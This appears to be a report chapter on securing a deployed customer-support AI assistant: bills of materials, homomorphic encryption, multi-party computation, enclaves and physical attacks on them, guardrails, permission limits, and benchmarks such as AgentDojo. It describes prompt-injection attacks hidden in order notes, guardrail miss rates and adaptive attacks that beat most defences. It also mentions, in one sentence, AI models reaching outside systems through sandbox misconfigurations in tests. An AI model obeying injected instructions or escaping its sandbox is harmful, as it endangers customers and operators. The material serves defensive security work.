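A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information in it. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, Smurf, researchers designed a detailed bill of materials with ten categories, including training data, software, performance and ethical considerations. Many entries depended on statements by the model's publisher that nobody else could verify.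 Filling in the form by hand also took too much work to repeat for many models.

For the second pilot, the team used the form on OPAL, the laboratory's internal platform for language models, and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions asked for information that Meta had not published. Others did not relate to any particular attack, so a reviewer would not have known how to use the answers. The team concluded that each question should address a specific threat, that the form should accept "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and that developers and operators needed separate questions, since an operator usually knows which version is running on the server but not how the base model was trained.

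The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), replaced much of the form with automated checks. For example, AIRS inspects a model's files to check that they use a safe format, rather than relying on an answer in a form. It blocks files that fail and saves a signed record of the result. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories, which cover the model's identity, the safety of its files, its structure, its behaviour in tests and its published evaluations. Only about eight fields are compulsory, including the file hashes and the results of the format checks.

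Nathanson and colleagues gave AIRS simple tests with clear right answers, using a quantized version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. AIRS correctly accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked a pickle file and rejected a safetensors file in which the team had changed one byte.

The checks on the model's behaviour were much less conclusive. One looked for signs of contaminated training data in the probabilities the model gave to pieces of text. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65 on contaminated data and 0.51 in a control test, with a sample of only 30. The team recommends using such results to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model. AIRS examines only the model, so its record for the support assistant would not cover the customer database, the refund function or prompt injections through either.

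There is no standard place to store much of this evidence. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared AIRS with two common bill-of-materials formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. SPDX had suitable fields for a model's identity and test scores. CycloneDX had little beyond basic identifying details, which supports OpenSSF's complaint about its coverage of machine learning. Neither had dedicated fields for blocked files, changes to a model's structure or behavioural test results. A team that wants to keep such results has to store them in separate files alongside the bill of materials.

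## What can encryption libraries protect, and at what cost?

A signature lets the company with the support assistant check where a model came from, but anyone who copies the signed file can still read it. To keep the fine-tuned weights and the customer records secret, the company has to encrypt them. Ordinary encryption protects data well while it is stored or sent between machines, but data in use is much harder to protect because a program normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it.

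### Stored data, data in transit and their keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The company would use symmetric encryption for model files, databases and backups, since it handles large files quickly and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt them. For messages between a customer's browser and the server, public-key encryption lets the two machines set up a shared key without already having a secret in common. Common operating systems, databases and browsers already include both kinds, and customers rarely notice the delay they add.

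Managing the keys takes more care than encrypting the files. If the company keeps a key on the same disk as the encrypted weights, a thief who copies the disk gets both. Companies usually avoid this by using a separate key-management service, which holds a master key that encrypts the keys to individual files. When the assistant's server starts, it sends the service a request to decrypt the model file's key. The service checks the server's identity and logs the request. The company can cut off a compromised server by changing one permission, and it can replace the master key without encrypting every file again. The company also needs a safe backup of the master key, because losing it would make all the files unreadable.

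Once the server has decrypted the weights and a customer's message, both sit unprotected in its memory. Microsoft points out that a cloud service therefore needs access to the keys to compute on customers' data, and needs rules to keep unauthorised employees away from them. A company that rents servers has to trust the provider to enforce those rules. Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and enclaves are three ways to reduce the need for that trust.

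### How homomorphic encryption works

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting it. A toy scheme for single digits shows how this is possible. The company chooses a secret key, 1001. To encrypt a digit m, it picks random whole numbers q and r and calculates:

c = 1001q + 10r + m

To decrypt c, the company divides it by 1001 and takes the last digit of the remainder. The term 10r is noise, which makes it harder for an outsider to work out the key from a collection of encrypted digits.

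Suppose the company encrypts 3 as 4027 (with q = 4 and r = 2) and 2 as 7039 (with q = 7 and r = 3). It sends both numbers to a cloud server that does not have the key.

1. **Addition.** The server adds the numbers and returns 11,066. Dividing by 1001 leaves a remainder of 55, which ends in 5, the sum of 3 and 2.
2. **Multiplication.** The server multiplies the numbers and returns 28,346,053. The remainder is 736, which ends in 6, the product of 3 and 2.
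3. **A second multiplication.** The server multiplies that product by 4027. The result should end in 8, because 6 × 3 = 18, but the remainder is 912 and the company reads 2.

The third answer is wrong because the noise, which grows much faster with multiplication than with addition, has become too large. The two original remainders were 23 and 32. Their sum, 55, and product, 736, are both smaller than the key, 1001. Multiplying 736 by 23 gives 16,928, which is larger than the key, so dividing by 1001 no longer leaves that number as the remainder.

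An attacker could break this toy scheme in moments. Practical schemes replace the single numbers with polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and they also have to control noise.

The server reduces the noise with a technique called bootstrapping, because it has no key with which to decrypt the result and encrypt it again. In outline, the company gives the server an encrypted copy of the key, and the server carries out the decryption steps as another calculation on encrypted data. This produces a new encryption of the same value, with little enough noise to allow further multiplications.

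CKKS, the scheme used in much of the recent work on encrypted language models, measures the room left for computation in levels. Each multiplication uses up one level, and the server has to bootstrap when none remain (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026, *Cachemir*). CKKS results are approximate, which a neural network can usually tolerate. One CKKS ciphertext (a piece of encrypted data) can hold thousands of numbers, so the server can add or multiply them all at once.

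Neural networks also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which CKKS cannot calculate directly. Developers replace each with a polynomial that closely matches it over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* that a wider range requires a more complex polynomial. A few unusually large values inside the model can therefore slow the whole calculation. The team chose its ranges from sample texts and added a safety margin in case a new prompt produced values outside them.

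### Waiting for an encrypted language model

Fan and colleagues built Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on encrypted prompts. The user's computer converts the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server runs all 32 layers of the model and returns an encrypted result. A prompt of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds and 58.9 GiB of memory on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The same calculation took 1,651.9 seconds with an earlier way of arranging the numbers inside the ciphertexts.

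*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter delay of 94.5 seconds for 128 private tokens on one H100. With eight H100s, the system took 25.3 seconds, which is less than four times as fast. Many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and the GPUs lose time exchanging data.

These times are only for processing the prompt. Yu and colleagues report that their system, Cachemir, takes just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate each token of the reply with the same model. At that rate, a 50-token answer from the support assistant would take more than 80 minutes.

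Faster bootstrapping alone would not solve this. *MOAI* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B processes one token, multiplying by the weight matrices takes about three-quarters of the time in each layer, and bootstrapping takes about 14%.

Themis hides the prompt from a server operator who follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can. It does not hide the prompt's length or protect against an operator who deliberately returns a false result. The server also holds the weights unencrypted, so a cloud provider could copy them and search them for traces of customer records.

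Homomorphic encryption is more practical for small calculations. For example, a shop could encrypt a few figures about an order and send them to an outside firm that calculates a fraud score with a linear formula. Only the shop could decrypt the score. Microsoft recommends the technique for fairly light calculations when strict privacy rules forbid unencrypted processing in the cloud.

Homomorphic encryption lets a company calculate on customers' encrypted messages without decrypting them. If each customer kept a private key, the company could not read the results, so its staff could not use them to investigate a complaint.

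### Four homomorphic encryption libraries

OpenFHE supports all the major homomorphic schemes and has a two-clause BSD licence, which allows commercial use. Bazel's *openfhe* (2026) lists version 1.5.1, released on 10 April 2026, as the current version. For these reasons, OpenFHE is probably the best starting point of the four for a new commercial project.

Microsoft SEAL, now at version 4.3, has the similarly permissive MIT licence. It offers the CKKS scheme for approximate calculations, and BFV and BGV for exact calculations with whole numbers. Microsoft warns that the library has a steep learning curve and that an inefficient program can be several orders of magnitude slower than an efficient one. Comparing or sorting encrypted values is usually impractical, and a program cannot use an encrypted value to decide what to do next, so the company could not simply move its refund rules into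 SEAL. Microsoft has also stopped publishing ready-made packages for .NET, its programming platform, so .NET developers who want a newer version have to build one themselves.

TenSEAL adds a Python interface to SEAL, with ready-made operations on vectors and tables of numbers. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and version 0.3.18 supports recent versions of Python. Developers using it still have to choose encryption settings that determine the level of security and how many operations fit within the noise limit. The newest ready-made container image dates from 2021, and the project's maintainers warn against relying on these images. One of the project's two build systems is broken.

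Concrete ML, a library from the company Zama, aims to make homomorphic encryption easier for data scientists to use. Zama said version 1.9 improved the library's method for fine-tuning language models on encrypted data. DepScope's *concrete-ml* lists that version, from April 2025, as the latest and gives the project 5 points out of 25 for maintenance.

Concrete ML's licence is the main obstacle for a business. Zama publishes the code under the BSD-3-Clause-Clear licence and lets people use its patents for free in research, evaluation, prototypes and personal projects. Commercial use requires a separate paid licence, so the company could test Concrete ML for free but would have to pay before using it in the support assistant.

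### Splitting a secret between servers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A common method splits each secret number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each server.

Suppose the company wants two servers to calculate 3x + 2y, where x = 5 and y = 7, without revealing x or y to either server. The calculation is modulo 101, so numbers return to 0 when they reach 101, as the minutes on a clock do at 60.

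1. The company splits x into 60, chosen at random, and 46. These add up to 106, which is 5 modulo 101.
2. It splits y into 90, also chosen at random, and 18. These add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101.
3. The first server receives 60 and 90. It calculates 3 × 60 + 2 × 90 = 360, which is 57 modulo 101.
4. The second server receives 46 and 18. It calculates 3 × 46 + 2 × 18 = 174, which is 73 modulo 101.
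5. The company adds 57 and 73 to get 130, which is 29 modulo 101. This is the correct answer, because 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29.

The number 60 gives the first server no information about x, because the company was equally likely to pick 60 whatever x was. The same is true of the second server's 46 without the 60.

Each server could do this calculation alone because the multipliers, 3 and 2, were public. Multiplying x by y is harder because the product (60 + 46) × (90 + 18) includes 60 × 18 and 46 × 90, and neither server has both numbers in either pair.

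The usual solution relies on random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose a = 20, b = 30 and c = ab = 600, which is 95 modulo 101. Each server has a share of a, b and c but does not know their values. The servers exchange messages that reveal only x − a = −15 and y − b = −23. Since a and b are random and secret, these differences say nothing about x or y. The servers can then use the formula:

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

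Each server calculates its share of the right-hand side. Together the shares give 95 − 450 − 460 + 345 = −470, which is 35 modulo 101, and 35 is the product of 5 and 7. Every multiplication of two secrets uses up a new set of random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages.

Non-linear steps take longer. For example, a server's random-looking share does not show whether a secret number is positive. One approach is to convert the number into shares of its binary digits and then run a series of operations on those digits, many of which need further messages. A language model has non-linear steps in every layer, so the delays add up even on a fast network.

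### What multi-party computation needs in practice

*CrypTen* (Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) describes two main uses for multi-party computation in machine learning. Several owners can train a model on their combined data without showing it to one another, or one party can run its private model on another's private data. Multi-party computation can therefore hide the weights as well as the prompts, whereas Themis hides only the prompts.

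The protection fails if the servers pool their shares. In the two-server example, anyone who obtained both 60 and 46 could add them and recover x. If the company rented both servers from one cloud provider, it would have little protection against that provider. Many systems also assume that every server follows the protocol. Methods that detect or withstand cheating usually require more computing and communication.

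CrypTen, an MIT-licensed library for PyTorch, lets developers run familiar neural-network code on secret shares. Its developers say that it is mainly for research and not ready for production. *Multi-Protocol SPDZ* describes MP-SPDZ, software for comparing many protocols, including some that work when most parties are dishonest. The MP-SPDZ release list includes support for BERT, a language model older and much smaller than Llama-3-8B, and a fix for a minor security flaw. A team could use either tool to test whether an idea is feasible, but neither is a ready-made way to protect a support assistant.

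Adding parties increases the delay even before any data crosses a network. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured CrypTen on two small neural networks. In the fastest setting, the delay rose from about 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 milliseconds with four.

Large language models take far longer. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first multi-party system to run a model with seven billion weights, and it took about five minutes to generate each token with three parties. The survey found that most tests of cryptographic methods stop at models the size of BERT. PUMA dates from 2023, so its speed is a poor guide to what the best current software could do, but there is little evidence that newer systems have solved the speed problem.

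Some reported delays also exclude preparation time. *FuseFSS* (2026), which describes a two-server system, reports the time and communication needed during a request separately from the time needed to generate keys in advance. A company with a constant stream of customers has to account for both, because every request uses up new keys.

### How an enclave earns a key

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Unlike the other two methods, an enclave decrypts the data and runs the model normally. Some older enclaves protect a single program. Newer ones, such as those using Intel TDX, can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs.

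The company needs proof that a rented machine really is running the right software in an enclave before it hands over the key to its weights. The process of providing this proof is called remote attestation. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The company encrypts its model file and keeps the key in its own key-management service.
2. The cloud server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, known as a measurement.
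3. The key-management service sends the machine a new random number, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old proof.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
5. The service checks both reports and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The software there decrypts the weights and starts the model.

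The measurement helps only if the company knows what software should produce it. With open-source software, the company can inspect the code, build the program itself and, if the build is repeatable, calculate the expected measurement. Like a signature on a model file, the proof identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws.

Several open-source programs already run in GPU enclaves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for serving language models, and Megatron, a library for training them. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that handles attestation for a model running on NVIDIA's Triton server. The system added no measurable delay once the model was running in a protected virtual machine.

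### What enclaves cost on current GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each test with the protection on and off, on the same server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With a good configuration, the protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 1–3%. The reduction was about 1.5% for a model running on four GPUs with 229 billion weights, far more than any model in the homomorphic tests had. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower with the protection on.

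Standard software could lose 30–40% of its speed in an enclave. The GPU performs calculations almost as fast as it does outside one, but the processor has to encrypt the instructions and data it sends to the GPU. Each instruction took about 15.7 microseconds to send with protection and 3.5 without, and generating a single token can require many instructions.

To measure this effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that sent about 181 instructions for each simulated step of text generation. A step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they recorded the instructions once and had the GPU replay them as a group, a step took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it. The company should therefore measure its own setup before deciding that enclaves are too slow.

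Results on the older H100 vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that the number of tokens processed per second fell by 4–8%, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs or more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that customers' waiting time rose by about 21% with Mistral-7B and 27–30% with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the newer H200, *EnclaveX* also found the largest slowdowns with short inputs and small groups of requests. A support assistant that answers one short question at a time might therefore slow down more than the best results suggest, but even a 30% increase would only lengthen a two-second wait to 2.6 seconds.

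### Attackers who can touch the machine

Enclaves appeal to companies that rent computers because, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains, they are meant to reduce how much users must trust remote servers. Physical attacks published since 2025 have weakened that promise.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports, from Intel and AMD enclaves. Some of the machines were fully up to date. The researchers also used stolen attestation keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs. Two other attacks on enclaves had come out weeks earlier.

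A stolen attestation key is especially serious because it can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The company's key-management service would receive a valid attestation report and send the machine the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker could then decrypt the model and read any customer messages sent to that machine.

Customers cannot count on an update to fix this. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because its enclave technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, include people with physical access among the threats that confidential computing addresses. Their measurements are good evidence about speed, but they do not support this claim because the study did not test security.

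TEE.fail was a research demonstration of a vulnerability, not an incident. The attack requires physical access to the server, which remote attackers and off-site administrators would not have. An enclave can still make it much harder for them to read the company's data. But the company has to trust whoever can enter the data centre and open the machines, usually the cloud provider's staff and contractors.

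### The three methods compared

The measurements below come from different models, machines and tasks, so small differences between the results mean little. But the gap between enclaves and the other two methods is too large to be explained by the different test setups.

| Method | Measurement | Model size | Whom the data's owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 366.4 seconds to read 128 tokens on one H100 (Fan and colleagues, 2026) | 8 billion weights | The server to calculate correctly, but not to keep the prompt secret |
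| Homomorphic encryption | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens on one H100, or 25.3 on eight (You and colleagues, 2026) | 8 billion | Same as above |
| Homomorphic encryption | Just under 100 seconds to generate each token on a GPU (Yu and colleagues, 2026) | 8 billion | Same as above |
| Multi-party computation | About 5 minutes to generate each token with PUMA (2023 system, cited in *From Models to Services*, 2026) | 7 billion | The parties to follow the protocol and not pool their shares |
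| Enclave on H100 | 4–8% fewer tokens per second (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) | Llama 2 family, 7–70 billion in the processor tests | Chip makers, the software in the enclave and anyone with physical access |
| Enclave on H100 | 21% longer wait for the smaller model and 27–30% for the larger (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026) | 7 billion and 30 billion | Same as above |
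| Enclave on B200 | About 1.5% fewer tokens per second on four GPUs (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) | 229 billion | Same as above |

For the support assistant, only an enclave is fast enough to protect a live conversation from a cloud provider's remote administrators. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are slower but do not rely on a chip maker's secret keys. A company might accept the delay for a small calculation or a job that can run overnight. If the company owns its servers and trusts the people who run them, ordinary encryption and careful key management may be enough.

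### Attacks that encryption leaves untouched

None of these methods prevents prompt injection. A customer can type malicious instructions into the chat window, and the browser will encrypt them like any other message. An enclave then decrypts the message and passes it to the model. With homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, the message stays hidden from the servers, but it still affects the model's output. Encryption will not stop an assistant from issuing a large refund if it has permission to do so.

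Encryption also preserves any faults already in the model. A backdoor from poisoned training data works the same way in an enclave, and an altered photograph can still fool an image classifier. Attackers can still copy a model by collecting its answers, or prompt it to repeat customer records from its training data. Using differential privacy during training can limit leaks of those records, but encrypting the model afterwards cannot.

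An attacker who steals a staff member's password may not need to break the encryption, because the system decrypts data for authorised users. Software flaws can also expose data. If a company ran a vulnerable version of LangFlow inside an enclave, an attacker who exploited the flaw could read whatever LangFlow could read.

Hiding prompts from the server can make some attacks harder to detect, because an ordinary guardrail on that server cannot check them for jailbreaks and staff cannot look for suspicious messages in its logs. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a guardrail that works with homomorphic encryption, but the check adds computation to a system that is already slow. An enclave avoids this problem because the company can run an ordinary guardrail inside it, next to the model.

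## How do guardrails and permission limits work once a system is live?

Once a customer support assistant is live, the company can use guardrails to recognise and block attacks. It can also limit what the assistant is permitted to do, so that an attack that manipulates the model causes less harm. Encrypting a customer's message does not stop the assistant from following malicious instructions in it.

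### Where to check a request

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The company can check the request at four points:

1. **User input.** Before the message reaches the model, a filter can look for jailbreaks and prompt injections.
2. **Retrieved documents.** The assistant fetches the order, its notes and the returns policy. A filter can search this text for instructions that an attacker has hidden in it.
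3. **Tool calls.** The model asks the payment system for a £30 refund. Before the money moves, a program can check that the customer bought a kettle, paid at least £30 and has not already had a refund.
4. **Output.** The model writes a reply. Before the customer sees it, a filter can look for another customer's address or parts of the system prompt.

Many guardrails suit only some of these points. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* says that developers train most guardrail models on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, could not test two of Meta's guardrails on attacks against tool-using agents because neither accepts a description of the agent's tools.

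### Rules, small classifiers and larger models

A guardrail, like a scanner's evaluator, can use fixed rules or a language model, with much the same strengths and weaknesses. On a live system, a large model also makes the customer wait longer. A third option is a small classifier that scores each text, and the company decides how high a score triggers an alarm.

LLM Guard, from Protect AI, runs a series of checks on inputs and outputs. Some are rules, such as searches for passwords or banned phrases, and others are small classifiers. Its prompt injection check uses a classifier that Protect AI trained on examples of attacks.

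Meta's LlamaFirewall combines all three methods. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe its main parts in *LlamaFirewall*. Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of the small classifier in Purple Llama, can check both users' messages and text from untrusted sources, according to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*. Agent Alignment Checks, which Meta called experimental at release, uses a language model to read an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal. CodeShield uses rules to find insecure code, so it would add little to an assistant that only writes messages to customers. Developers can also add their own checks by writing search patterns or prompts.

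NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for a whole conversation in a language called Colang. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the software converts a customer's message into a list of numbers and looks for a stored example with a similar meaning. "I want my money back" and "Can you refund me?" could both start the same procedure, which might begin with a request for an order number. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists three kinds of rule, which keep a conversation on topic, block harmful or false content, and prevent dangerous calls to other software.

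NeMo Guardrails can check retrieved documents as well as inputs and outputs. But *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) found that the toolkit relied heavily on large language models to choose the next step and had no control over the cost of a request. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which introduced the toolkit, advises developers to test their rules thoroughly before putting them into production.

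A guardrail that works well against one type of attack may be poor against another. Fomin measured how often two of Meta's guardrails detected each type:

| Type of message | Prompt Guard 2 flagged | Llama Guard flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% |
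| Harmless messages | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard is excellent at recognising plainly harmful requests, but it would miss most instructions hidden in order notes. Protect AI's classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless messages. Independent confirmation would be useful because Fomin works for a security company and was comparing these products with a new detection method.

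### Ten guardrail models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% correctly, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

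Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts during training. But the public set also included about 500 harmless conversations, which most of the models classified easily, while the new set had only 10 harmless prompts.

Young's totals let us compare results on the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard correctly classified about 90% of the public ones and 29–36% of the new ones, so its drop in accuracy was real. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B appeared to lose 26 points, but it recognised only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian's small loss is no reason to choose it, because it correctly classified only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and 65.7% of the harmless ones.

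The sample of new prompts was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction. Young also designed these prompts to look like ordinary professional requests. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a supplier database. A guardrail cannot determine from that message whether the person is lying, and a good assistant might reasonably explain the official procedure.

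The instructions a developer puts around each prompt can also change the result. When Young tried seven templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Granite Guardian did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. The company should therefore treat any unexpected answer from a guardrail as a failed check and never show it to the customer.

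Fomin found further evidence that tests on familiar data overstate how well a detector works. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector scored 0.996 on new examples from the datasets used to train it. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the detector on it, the score fell to 0.912.

Newer tests show no clear winner. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces its own guardrail model, scores Qwen3Guard at 0.948 out of 1 on one set of prompts and 0.108 on another. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models and found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Young had found the opposite. In that test, ShieldGemma-9B passed 95.9% of harmless prompts but caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. The company therefore needs to test a guardrail on its own customers' messages and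 on the attacks it expects.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests raises 900 real alarms. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

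If the filter blocked every flagged request, 9,990 honest customers would have to try again or give up. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take 363 hours, and 100 attacks would still get through without raising an alarm.

The same calculation with Fomin's results for indirect prompt injection gives:

| Filter | Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms, out of 999,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
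|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 373 | 3,996 | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard | 274 | 29,970 | 0.9% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 80 | 41,958 | 0.2% |

These figures are only illustrations, since a shop's messages differ from Fomin's test data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. At 0.1%, the filter in the example would raise 999 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. But a filter can also achieve a low rate by flagging very little, so the company also has to check how many attacks the filter misses.

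Adding more checks can increase false alarms. If a request passes through four independent filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, about 3.9% of harmless requests will set off at least one. A milder response to flags reduces the harm from false alarms. For example, the assistant could keep answering questions in a flagged conversation but be unable to issue refunds until a staff member has reviewed the conversation.

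### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Permission limits restrict what a system can do, whether or not it recognises an attack. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. For example, the support assistant's database account could let it see only the logged-in customer's orders. The database should take the customer's identity from the login rather than from the model, because an attacker might persuade the model to supply another customer's name.

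The assistant could open customers' attachments in a sandbox, an isolated environment like the container in which a team can open an unfamiliar pickle file. This protection depends on the sandbox's settings, and mistakes in them allowed AI models to reach outside systems during several tests in 2026.

Fixed rules on tool calls limit what each tool will accept. For example, the payment system could refuse any refund above £50, or any payment to a card other than the one the customer used. Progent is an open-source program that checks the name and details of each tool call against such rules. A language model writes the rules, but ordinary code enforces them. Developers can add Progent without changing the agent itself, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

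The most thorough designs separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a system called CaMeL does this with two language models. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise an order and email the summary to the customer, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the order notes to send the summary to another address.

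1. The "privileged" model reads the staff member's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the order, summarises the notes, looks up the customer's email address and sends the message.
2. The "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything even if it obeys the attacker.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks that the address came from the customer's account and that the company's rules allow this customer to see the summary.

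The attacker can still make the summary false or misleading but cannot redirect the email. CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results.

CaMeL and similar designs usually assume that the person giving the instructions is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a company's own staff but not for strangers in a public chat window. If a dishonest customer asks for a refund they aren't owed, the privileged model may write a program to issue it. The company therefore still needs narrow permissions and refund rules that apply no matter who is asking.

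### Security and useful work on AgentDojo

A defence could stop every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything, so a fair test also has to measure useful work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does both in simulated applications, including email, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a task with an attacker's goal. For example, an agent might have to pay a bill, but the text it reads contains an instruction to send money to someone else. Software checks what the agent did, so no language model has to judge the result.

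The original results for GPT-4o, now an old model, show how much the choice of defence matters:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Special symbols around untrusted text | 72.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
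| Only tools chosen before reading untrusted text | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

Protect AI's classifier and the tool limit stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier often halted harmless tasks. The tool limit works well when the user wants to read something and the attacker wants to send or change something. It cannot help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the security tests. The support assistant would have this problem whenever it handled a genuine refund.

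Later systems have lower reported attack success rates. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to prevent, but it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard 2 alone cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%. Adding Agent Alignment Checks lowered the rate to 1.75%, with 42.7% of tasks completed. These tests used different models, so they don't show which system is best.

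AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something new. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. In real work, an agent may have to follow an instruction such as "log in first" to finish a purchase.

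Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks that require agents to change their plans and contain helpful instructions. CaMeL completed far fewer of these because it depends on its initial plan. Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard, a similar filter, blocked so many helpful instructions that agents completed almost nothing. Prompt Guard 2 interfered less but let too many attacks through. CaMeL may suit a support assistant with a few fixed procedures better than a general office agent, but the company would have to test this on its own tasks.

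*Indirect Prompt Injections* found errors in AgentDojo's code and in the way it measures success. It also reports that two simple filters, on the data going into and out of an agent's tools, either stopped every attack or allowed the lowest rate of successful attacks on four public benchmarks. Such good results from simple filters suggest that the benchmarks' attacks are too easy.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

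Most of these results come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of 12 published defences, including Prompt Guard and methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

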